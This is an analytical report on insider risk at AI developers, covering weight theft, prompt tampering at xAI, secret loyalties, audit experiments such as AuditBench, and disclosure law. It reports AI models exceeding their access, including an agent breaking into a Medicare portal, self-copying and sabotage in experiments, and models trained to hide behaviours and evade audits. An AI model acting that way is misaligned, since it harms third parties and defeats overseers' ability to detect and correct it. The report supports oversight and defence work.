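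Whether a stolen insight is worth more than stolen weights depends on the thief. Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately, while an insight helps only someone who can afford to train a model, though they can reuse it in every later model. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that obtained a year of such improvements could do roughly the same work with a third of the computing power.

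The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which the managers of the Manhattan Project also relied on. The study sets out five insight security levels, which come on top of the levels for weights:

- At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. Leavers go through a structured exit procedure, and the company protects whistleblowers.
- At the third, the company creates formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements. It bans personal devices from AI research, restricts screenshots and uses software to look for unusual behaviour.
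- At the fourth, access to the most sensitive insights requires two people. Staff must report certain relationships and submit publications for review, and the company plants false information to trace leaks.
- At the fifth, nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments or works on insights from home. Some staff may have to live on site.

The list of security measures includes protection for whistleblowers, which is surprising but sensible, because an employee with a trusted place to report a danger has less reason to take the evidence elsewhere. But the fourth level's rules would make it easier to identify anyone who disclosed information, and a company could use them against whistleblowers as easily as against spies.

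Dividing a system's internals into compartments reduces how much each employee knows, so an employee who leaves can take less with them. It can't stop them from remembering what they learned.

### What the companies say about insiders

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders it did not expect to stop. When it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth. But it had just amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the ASL-3 security target. These were, roughly, people who had lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who could request more access, and they include many of those best able to steal a model.

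The exclusion doesn't mean that Anthropic had no defences against these employees. Admitting a limit is also more useful to outsiders than promising to stop everybody. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording is better evidence of what it thought it could achieve at the time than of its controls today.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which borrowed RAND's levels, recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They reserved higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Since RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, the SL2 recommendation implicitly left them out. Google may well do more in practice, particularly after the Ding case, but the framework did not commit it to doing so for models at that level.

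OpenAI's aim covers more people than Anthropic's 2025 target. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that are robust to malicious actors "either internal or external", as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). In October 2023 the company announced that it was investing in insider-threat safeguards and that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Microsoft's staff could therefore be insiders too. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's aim how many employees can access the weights or whether anybody reads the logs.

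All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which obliges signatories to protect against insider threats. European officials can cite the code when they ask about the controls. Others can't tell from the companies' statements which of the three is safest, because the statements differ too much in form and include too few numbers.

### OpenAI's shared repository

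In November 2026 Reuters published the most detailed account so far of how widely information circulated inside OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices described years of internal warnings, according to the version in The Indian Express. Some staff had raised concerns with top executives and the board before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Several of them came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

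They complained mainly about a "monorepo", a single repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models.

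OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. Reuters also learned that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

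The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the sources mostly describe the past several years and OpenAI mostly describes the present. OpenAI's defence of the monorepo is convincing about weights but less so about insights, since "much of" the sensitive work could leave out a good deal. The sources are anonymous and may remember the arguments they lost more vividly than the improvements that followed. But if the report about Sottiaux is right, OpenAI itself concluded this summer that it had a lot of work to do.

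A repository open to most engineers is also open to anyone who takes over an engineer's account. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its monorepo. OpenAI thanked the researchers and took steps to reduce the risk. Restricting what each employee can see therefore limits what an intruder can take, even if every employee is loyal.

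### What security costs in speed and openness

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. This plausibly describes their incentives, because slower research hurts the company itself, while much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people.

How much access controls slow a company down depends on what it is trying to protect. Relatively few employees need to read weights directly, and RAND thinks good interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. But under RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), the security team could veto product decisions, which most fast-growing companies would resist.

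Protecting insights interferes with ordinary conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at their first two levels, noticeable constraints at the third, and a fundamental change in how the organisation works at the fourth and fifth. Strict compartments would prevent researchers from combining ideas from several areas, which is often how they make progress. AI companies also inherited a habit of open discussion from universities, and they use it to attract staff. The experts agreed that the strictest measures had serious drawbacks but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed them.

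Access controls also make oversight harder. A researcher who can see only her own compartment can't easily tell that a colleague's test result contradicts the public safety report. Wide access gives a spy more to steal, but it also lets more people notice when something is wrong.

Weights and insights don't need the same protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, as an example, a company that protects its weights at level four and its insights at level two. Something like this seems a reasonable starting point, with tighter compartments for the few insights that would stay valuable for years. A trick that competitors will discover independently within weeks hardly justifies restricting which employees can talk to each other.

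### AI agents with staff-level access

Developers now give AI agents access to code, documents and internal systems, but most rules about insiders were written for people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that US government bodies should treat these models as potential insiders, because models in experiments have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves. It recommends testing a model under realistic conditions before giving it access, monitoring it continuously and adding controls that hold even if it evades both. The paper overstates the similarity when it calls the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. A company can test a model thousands of times and record everything it does, but it can't deter a model with prison, and a flaw in one copy is probably present in all of them. The paper also accepts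 that bad behaviour in an artificial test needn't recur in real use. Even without bad intent, an agent can get around access limits by finding a restricted document for an employee who has no right to see it. (Alfozan allegedly put his questions about Saudi meetings to an internal tool.) Sensible permissions would let an agent see no more than the person it is working for, and often less.

### Reporting to the Pentagon

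A US Senate bill would require some developers to tell the government about these controls. Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would apply to a company that has or seeks Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

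Such contractors would have to report how they vet staff, control access, deal with insider threats and prevent models from being stolen or tampered with. They would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected thefts, sabotage and other serious incidents. They would have 72 hours to notify the department of anything that posed an acute risk to national security. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both houses. In October the bill was with the Senate committee.

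The contents of the reports would matter more than their frequency. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators how many people have each level of access, how they vet and monitor those people, and how often staff break the security rules. The researchers want this information kept in a confidential annex, because a public version could help a malicious insider. Figures like these would let an official compare companies in a way that their published policies don't.

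S. 5601 would require contractors to describe their controls, but the security guidance it calls for would be voluntary. A company with weak controls could comply by describing them accurately, although it might then lose the contract. The duty to report would fall on the company that sells to the Pentagon, so a defence firm that built its product on another company's model would have to file the report, even though it might know very little about who can copy that model's weights.

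## Could a few employees secretly change how the system behaves?

Someone who wants to tamper with an AI system needs permission to edit some part of it, and a one-sentence edit can reach every user within minutes. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because nothing has to leave the company. By xAI's own account, this kind of tampering happened there twice in 2025.

### The edits to Grok's prompt

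Grok is xAI's chatbot, and it also answers questions on X, Elon Musk's social network. In February 2025, several X users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI let users see, and noticed a new line telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out. He wrote, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should."

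He was partly right, because the open prompt let outsiders catch the change. But one employee had been able, without anyone else's approval, to alter what a public chatbot told people about his boss, Musk. Outsiders have only the company's word that Musk knew nothing about it.

Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked how often HBO had changed its streaming service's name, or what a baseball player earned. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI had a review process by then, and that whoever made the edit got around it. The company didn't say what happened to the person responsible.

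xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on "every prompt change", in the words of its statement as IT-Online quotes it. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The February edit was easy to catch because anyone could read the line, and the May edit because the replies were absurd. An instruction that made Grok describe one company slightly more favorably might have gone unnoticed for months.

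The published prompts soon proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI traced them to a software update that had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI described this as a mistake, not sabotage. But Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that some of the wording xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. He suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process clearly wasn't good enough.

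A chatbot's answers also depend on more than its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI had retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. An ordinary model update might also explain the shift, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when somebody asked for more openness about these other controls.

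### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has accused a former doctoral intern of sabotaging a model's training. It alleges that the intern, surnamed Tian, tampered with an internal project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and informed his university. Tian repeatedly denied the allegation. The company sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

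Rumours on Chinese social media put the damage much higher, at tens of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 graphics processors. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages* (2024) reports that ByteDance called these figures exaggerated. The company also said the interference had not affected its official projects. It had an interest in playing the incident down, but the damages it sought are consistent with a moderate loss of computing time.

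If the allegation is true, an intern with a workplace grievance was able to interfere with a training project over two months. But he wanted the training to go badly, and bad results eventually make people look for a cause. Someone who wants a model to secretly serve them would try to leave its test results unchanged.

### Where can behaviour be changed?

Companies seldom publish how many employees can edit each part of a system, so the numbers below are rough guesses for a large developer.

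| Point of change | Who can usually touch it | What trace a change leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Perhaps hundreds of staff and contractors, plus strangers whose web pages the company collects | The altered examples, if the company kept an exact copy of the data |
| Training code | Dozens of engineers | An edit history with the author, the time and the text of each change |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) | Perhaps a dozen people for any one model | A new set of weights, the examples, and a log of the training job |
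| System prompt | A small product team, or one person if nobody enforces review | An edit history, and the text itself if the company publishes it |
| Serving software, which passes requests to the model and returns its answers | Dozens of engineers | An edit history and a record of each release |

An edit to the prompt takes effect at once, and the company can undo it just as fast. A change to the training data may take months to reach the public, and the company may have to retrain the model to remove it. It is also much harder to detect than a sentence in a prompt, because nobody can tell from reading a file of a trillion numbers that the model favours a particular person.

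Serving software is easy to overlook. An engineer could make it add a sentence to certain users' requests, and an inspector who examined only the weights and the official prompt would find nothing wrong. Grok's failure in July began in this kind of code.

All these traces depend on someone keeping records and someone else reading them. An edit history is poor evidence if the person who made an edit can also alter the history.

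### A hidden limit that the company approved

In June 2026 Anthropic itself made Fable 5 weaken its answers, without telling users, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. For restricted cybersecurity and biology requests, the model instead passed users to a less powerful model and notified them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document.

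Critics found the paragraph within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage", and some safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic also objected. By the day after the release, the company had apologised and decided to make the limit visible. It had some reason to hide the limit, since it wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of use, but customers could no longer tell whether a weak answer was the system's best or had been deliberately made worse.

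Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000. An outsider sending random requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the limit at least once, and would then have to recognise that the answer had been weakened. A tester who already suspected something could start with questions about AI research. The critics didn't have to test for the limit because Anthropic had told them about it.

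Requiring a second employee's approval would not have prevented this, because the company wanted the change. Internal review protects against a rogue engineer, but when the company's leaders make the decision, someone outside the company has to be able to see it.

### Could a model have a secret loyalty?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long report from a research organisation, considers a much graver kind of change from the top. It argues that the leader of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Like a spy, such a model would seem to work for its users while it advanced someone else's interests. The argument has roughly five steps:

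1. AI systems will surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, cyberattacks and AI research, and governments and armed forces will rely on them.
2. AI will do most of the work of building new AI, so a chief executive could order a loyalty inserted without any human engineer knowing.
3. Each generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next, including the models that a military later buys.
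4. Outside auditors may miss it, because they have weaker AI than the company or too little access to internals and training data.
5. Whoever holds the loyalty of enough military systems could seize power without having to persuade soldiers to take part.

Forethought considers executives the most likely to insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, but says that a senior employee, a government official or a foreign adversary might also do so.

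The second step matters most for whether staff can be trusted. At present, the people who build a model are also a check on whoever runs the company. Suppose 30 engineers had to knowingly help build in a secret loyalty, and each had a 5% chance per year of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposed it within a year would be about 79%. If AI did most of the work and only three people knew, the chance would be about 14%.

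Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that deceptive models were still "basic and easy to discover", and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would take so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. Its argument therefore concerns systems far more advanced than those of 2025. It starts from the premise that armies will hand over fighting to autonomous machines, so a reader who doubts that can reject the argument.

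Another objection is that detection methods will improve along with concealment methods. Forethought accepts that they might, but argues that even with a good method, auditors can fail if they lack access. This seems right, and it means the danger depends partly on policy, because a government can require access.

Competition is another reason for doubt. A loyalty in one company's model gives no control over its rivals' models, and a government that buys from several suppliers could use one to check another. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with a single dominant project, so it recommends buying from several providers. But it expects fewer leading projects as costs rise.

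Forethought argues that safeguards should be in place before leaders see a clear opportunity to seize power, because they might not consider it until then. This doesn't assume that any current executive is plotting a coup, and presumably few want one. However, the argument does depend on what people might do in circumstances that have never existed.

The length of the chain is also a weakness. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. The overthrow of a government would then be unlikely, though even a 3% chance of it is alarming. Lesser harms don't require the last steps. A model that secretly favoured its maker in business advice, for example, would require no army and far less capable AI.

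Forethought wants developers to write rules that require their models to refuse to help with a coup or to insert a secret loyalty, and to have several independent groups test whether the models comply. It also wants audits of the models, their training data and their training code. It asks companies to share information about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power, and to give several independent parties access to the most capable systems. It wants governments to buy AI only from companies that adopt these measures, and to make sure that no single person directs enough military systems to stage a coup.

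It also says that security should be "robust against senior executives". This may be the hardest item to achieve, because executives usually appoint the security staff and can fire them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but points out that nobody inside a company can single-handedly abolish government oversight.

### Can auditors find a hidden behaviour?

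A few experiments have tried to measure how well auditors would do by training a model to misbehave in secret, then seeing whether other people can find out what is wrong with it. In a blind audit Anthropic ran in 2025, some teams trained models with hidden objectives and other teams, with varying access, had to uncover those objectives. According to the summary by Lamerton and Roger (2026) in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, methods that look inside the model could recover a hidden objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

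Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much larger in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the team counted a success if any guess was right.

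| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that wrote varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that gave access to a model's internals raised the average success rate only from about 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit. On most of the others, they made little difference or lowered it. The agent often had useful evidence but ignored it or drew the wrong conclusion from it. A patient human expert might do better with the same tools, since the agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models.

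The results depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but it added little on those that had learned it from examples and then been trained hardest not to confess. An insider would choose the method that is hardest to detect. The test was also easier than a real audit, because every model had a hidden behaviour. Real auditors don't know whether there is one to find, so they would need to know how often their tools raise a false alarm.

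Lamerton and Roger studied a case closer to what Forethought fears. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to favour one politician by encouraging users with extreme views to act on those views. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of test conversations with the right circumstances, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without them, and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. In ordinary conversation, they behaved almost exactly as before. The researchers then tried to bring out this loyalty in five ways, using conversation and prepared text, and varied what the auditor knew in advance.

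| What the auditor knew | How often the attempts exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That the model might have a hidden objective | 0% |
| That it might have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| Also the circumstances that trigger the loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Also whom it serves, but not the circumstances | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and the model |

Each of these rates comes from only 30 attempts, so the true rate behind any single zero could be almost 10%. But the zeros together cover 1,350 attempts across the three models, and that many attempts without a detection is hard to attribute to chance. Even the audits in which the automated auditor knew everything were inconclusive. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of them, but the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of its audits before anyone had trained it to be loyal.

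The models were small by commercial standards, and the auditors could not examine their internals, so the study provides little evidence about what a better-equipped auditor would find. But it weakens Forethought's remark that such deception is easy to discover, at least for an auditor who can only converse with the model.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of the data and rate how worrying each conversation was. The model picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms than when they were common. This is encouraging, but earlier research has shown that much smaller amounts of corrupted data can plant hidden behaviour, which can survive later safety training.

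False alarms become a serious problem when only a tiny share of the examples are planted. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million examples are bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 bad examples and about 10,000 harmless ones, so a human reviewer would find roughly one bad example in every 12 flagged. Reviewing them would be tedious but feasible, since a few real finds would be enough to start an investigation.

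IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on the same problem for several years. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that statistical checks on a model's weights are fast but lose their power on large models. A slower method, which works backwards to find whatever input activates the hidden behaviour, did better in the programme's contests. For large language models, the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

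Reese and colleagues also found that nobody can yet remove such a behaviour and be certain that the model is clean. A developer that discovered tampering would therefore be safer restoring a version from before the change, if it had kept one and knew when the change happened. A model can also accidentally learn a false shortcut from its data, such as linking cows with grass, and somebody can exploit it much like a planted one. So even an audit that finds a weakness may not show that an employee did anything wrong.

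### Making a secret change harder

Finished models are hard to inspect, so it makes sense to watch how they are made. Reese and colleagues recommend checking where models and data come from, testing models independently before using them in critical systems, and monitoring them afterwards, because no single safeguard is enough. An invented example shows what each kind of control can do. Marek, an engineer at Halden (the developer from the earlier examples), adds to the fine-tuning data some conversations in which the model recommends his brother's software firm.

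A second person has to approve the new data before Halden uses it. This would stop Marek only if the reviewer read the conversations and asked why the same firm appeared so often. xAI had a review process in May 2025 and someone bypassed it, so the system should block unapproved changes automatically rather than rely on staff to follow a rule.

Signed records make it harder for Marek to hide what he did. A computer calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file of data or code. Changing a single character in the file produces a different fingerprint. Halden signs each fingerprint with a digital key and stores it where Marek can't edit it. An auditor can later recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the file is the one Halden recorded.

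The fingerprint can't show that the data are harmless, because bad data have a valid fingerprint too. It also doesn't prove that the model learned from those files and nothing else. To prove that, the training machines would have to produce the record automatically, without an engineer handling it. Repeating the whole training run would usually cost too much, but an auditor could repeat a short part of it and check whether the result roughly matches the original.

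Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its developer's published rules. If Halden has promised in public that its model won't favour particular suppliers, a customer who notices the odd recommendations can show that something is wrong without knowing who caused it. Published prompts served the same purpose in February 2025. But that July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their leading models. A published prompt would not expose Marek, however, because he changed the weights.

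An independent auditor with access to the fine-tuning data would have the best chance of catching him. The experiments suggest that the auditor should ask for the weights, data, code and edit histories, not just the ability to chat with the model. Comparing the model with the version from before the latest training would also help. But an auditor whom Halden chooses and pays may be slow to suspect Halden's own managers.

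### How secrecy weakens these checks

All of these controls depend on someone looking, and the rules against theft reduce the number of people allowed to look. Under strict compartments, Marek's reviewer would probably come from his own small team and report to the same manager. Ines, who tests Halden's models, might notice the strange recommendations, but she couldn't open the fine-tuning data to find the cause. If she complained, she would have to rely on the team that made the change to explain the recommendations.

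Some controls, such as RAND's rules on approvals and delays, hinder both saboteurs and thieves. The conflict is over read access. A company can let very few people change the training data while letting many more inspect it in an isolated room like the one RAND describes for weights.

Letting more people read the data also makes a leak more likely, because they can remember what they saw. Suppose 40 people may read the data instead of four, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking something valuable. The risk of a leak over five years rises from 2% to 18%. If each reader also has a 5% chance of noticing a planted change, the chance that at least one does rises from about 19% to 87%. Adding readers seems worthwhile for fine-tuning data that shape a model's answers to millions of people. It seems less so for a training method that a reader could pass to a competitor from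 memory, where a handful of outside inspectors might be a better choice than dozens of additional staff.

Publishing prompts has a similar tradeoff, because people who want to get around a model's rules can read them too. But a prompt is worth far less to a thief than weights or training methods, and users can often get the model to reveal much of it anyway. Secrecy mainly protects the company from embarrassment, and it would have protected the employee who edited Grok's prompt in February.

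## Could staff hide a system from those with the power to stop it?

Internal review can't stop a deception that the company wants, and such a deception depends on loyal staff. Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests is a well-documented example.

### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. Supervisors realised that the company couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would want to buy. So its engineers wrote software that recognised the laboratory emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. The software let the emissions controls work properly during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen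 AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. About 585,000 cars sold in America had such software. Worldwide, as many as 11 million may have had it, according to DW's *Volkswagen admits guilt in US criminal charges*.

VW pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed a statement of facts with the US Department of Justice that describes what its staff did. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that similar software from Audi, a VW subsidiary, was pure test-cheating and that they could not use it in that form. That autumn, lower-level engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. The team argued about the project again in October 2007, and a supervisor again let it proceed.

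In 2012 some of the cars began to break down. Engineers suspected the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then improved the software so that it also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which doesn't happen when a car is tested on rollers. VW installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

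The concealment lasted about nine years. The statement doesn't give the total number of employees who knew. It describes six supervisors and an unspecified number of engineers, and reports that about 40 people deleted files near the end. If 40 people had known throughout, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling an outsider, the earlier formula gives about a 70% chance that all of them would keep quiet for nine years, so the silence can be explained without extraordinary loyalty.

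Outside testing exposed the cheating. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from three cars driven on ordinary roads, and two of them, both VW diesels, emitted far more than the limit. For well over a year, VW's staff gave American regulators false explanations. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with California's air regulator that would have continued the deception. At the meeting, an employee ignored the script and explained that the cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road.

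Some of what happened at VW could easily happen at an AI company. VW's engineers objected repeatedly, but only to managers who wanted the software, and the statement records no engineer going to a regulator before 2015. The regulators relied on the company's own applications, each with a signed assurance about the emissions controls. When an insider told them the truth, they already had most of the evidence and were threatening not to certify the next year's cars.

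The comparison fails in other ways, most of which make AI harder to inspect. The university researchers could test a VW on the road, but outsiders have no independent access to a model that runs only on the company's own computers. The researchers could also compare their readings with a legal limit, and no such number exists for how dangerous a model is. VW had to write and maintain software to cheat the tests, whereas a company can conceal an internal model just by not mentioning it. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it without any employee having programmed it to, in which case honest staff would pass on a misleading result.

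### What must a company report about a model it has not released?

AI companies often use their own models well before the public hears of them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before its release, according to Delaney and colleagues. Staff may also work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters.

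California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require large developers, in nearly identical text, to publish a framework. It must describe, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both laws require developers to follow their frameworks, but neither sets a minimum standard, so a framework can be weak.

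EU rules are less clear. The AI Act requires providers to assess risks from the development and use of the most capable general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify whether a company's private use counts. The code of practice partly resolves this for companies that have signed it, by defining "use" to include their own. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

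A quarterly summary can miss a whole deployment. If Halden began using a new model the day after filing one, six weeks of private use would be over before the next was due. Delaney and colleagues would therefore require a new report within 14 days whenever a change undermines the company's argument that its internal use is safe. They also want each report to present the strongest case against its conclusion. Under that rule, Halden could still have blamed a faulty test setup for the six trials in which its model tried to copy itself, but it would have had to report them.

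Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of disclosures and suggest splitting most of it between a public summary and a confidential version for regulators or trusted evaluators. In outline:

| Subject | For the public | In confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broadly, how far internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyberattacks | Detailed use of computing power; at first, which unreleased models are related |
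| Use | The kinds of task, such as coding or producing training data | Which parts of the training process the models work on, and how independently |
| Safety measures | A general account of training and monitoring | How particular monitors work and where tests found them weak |
| Governance | A summary of the rules for staff | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

They would put four items first, including the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. That figure would also give an official some idea of how many people could notice a problem.

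They concede that outsiders can't easily check such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can later be used to show that a claim was false. This is hard to accept after VW, whose staff put false assurances in writing for new models year after year. The written record mattered only once somebody had tested the cars independently. A written duty to report still helps, because several employees would have to lie to hide a system, rather than just stay silent, and some of them may refuse.

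### The Medicare breach

An incident in 2026 tested how quickly a company tells those affected. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

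| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |

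Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the Australian dates, which come from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the breach while searching the records of billions of agent runs, a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The 55 days before the discovery look like a failure of monitoring, since there is no sign that anybody knew. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and Australia didn't.

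OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The email is consistent with his account, since it went to a public inbox for security tip-offs and described a "security vulnerability". Nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours.

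The explanation is plausible, and nothing published suggests that OpenAI planned to hide the breach permanently. But 29 days is about twice as long as California allows for reporting a critical safety incident, although a breach that hurt nobody and exposed no patient records probably wouldn't count as one. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government therefore depended on OpenAI to search its own logs, recognise what it had found and decide to write. OpenAI says it will now notify first and investigate afterwards. It told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, and it supports a legal duty to report.

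The officials weren't eager for publicity either. The agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public may not learn of a failure even when the government does, because a regulator may have its own reasons to keep it quiet.

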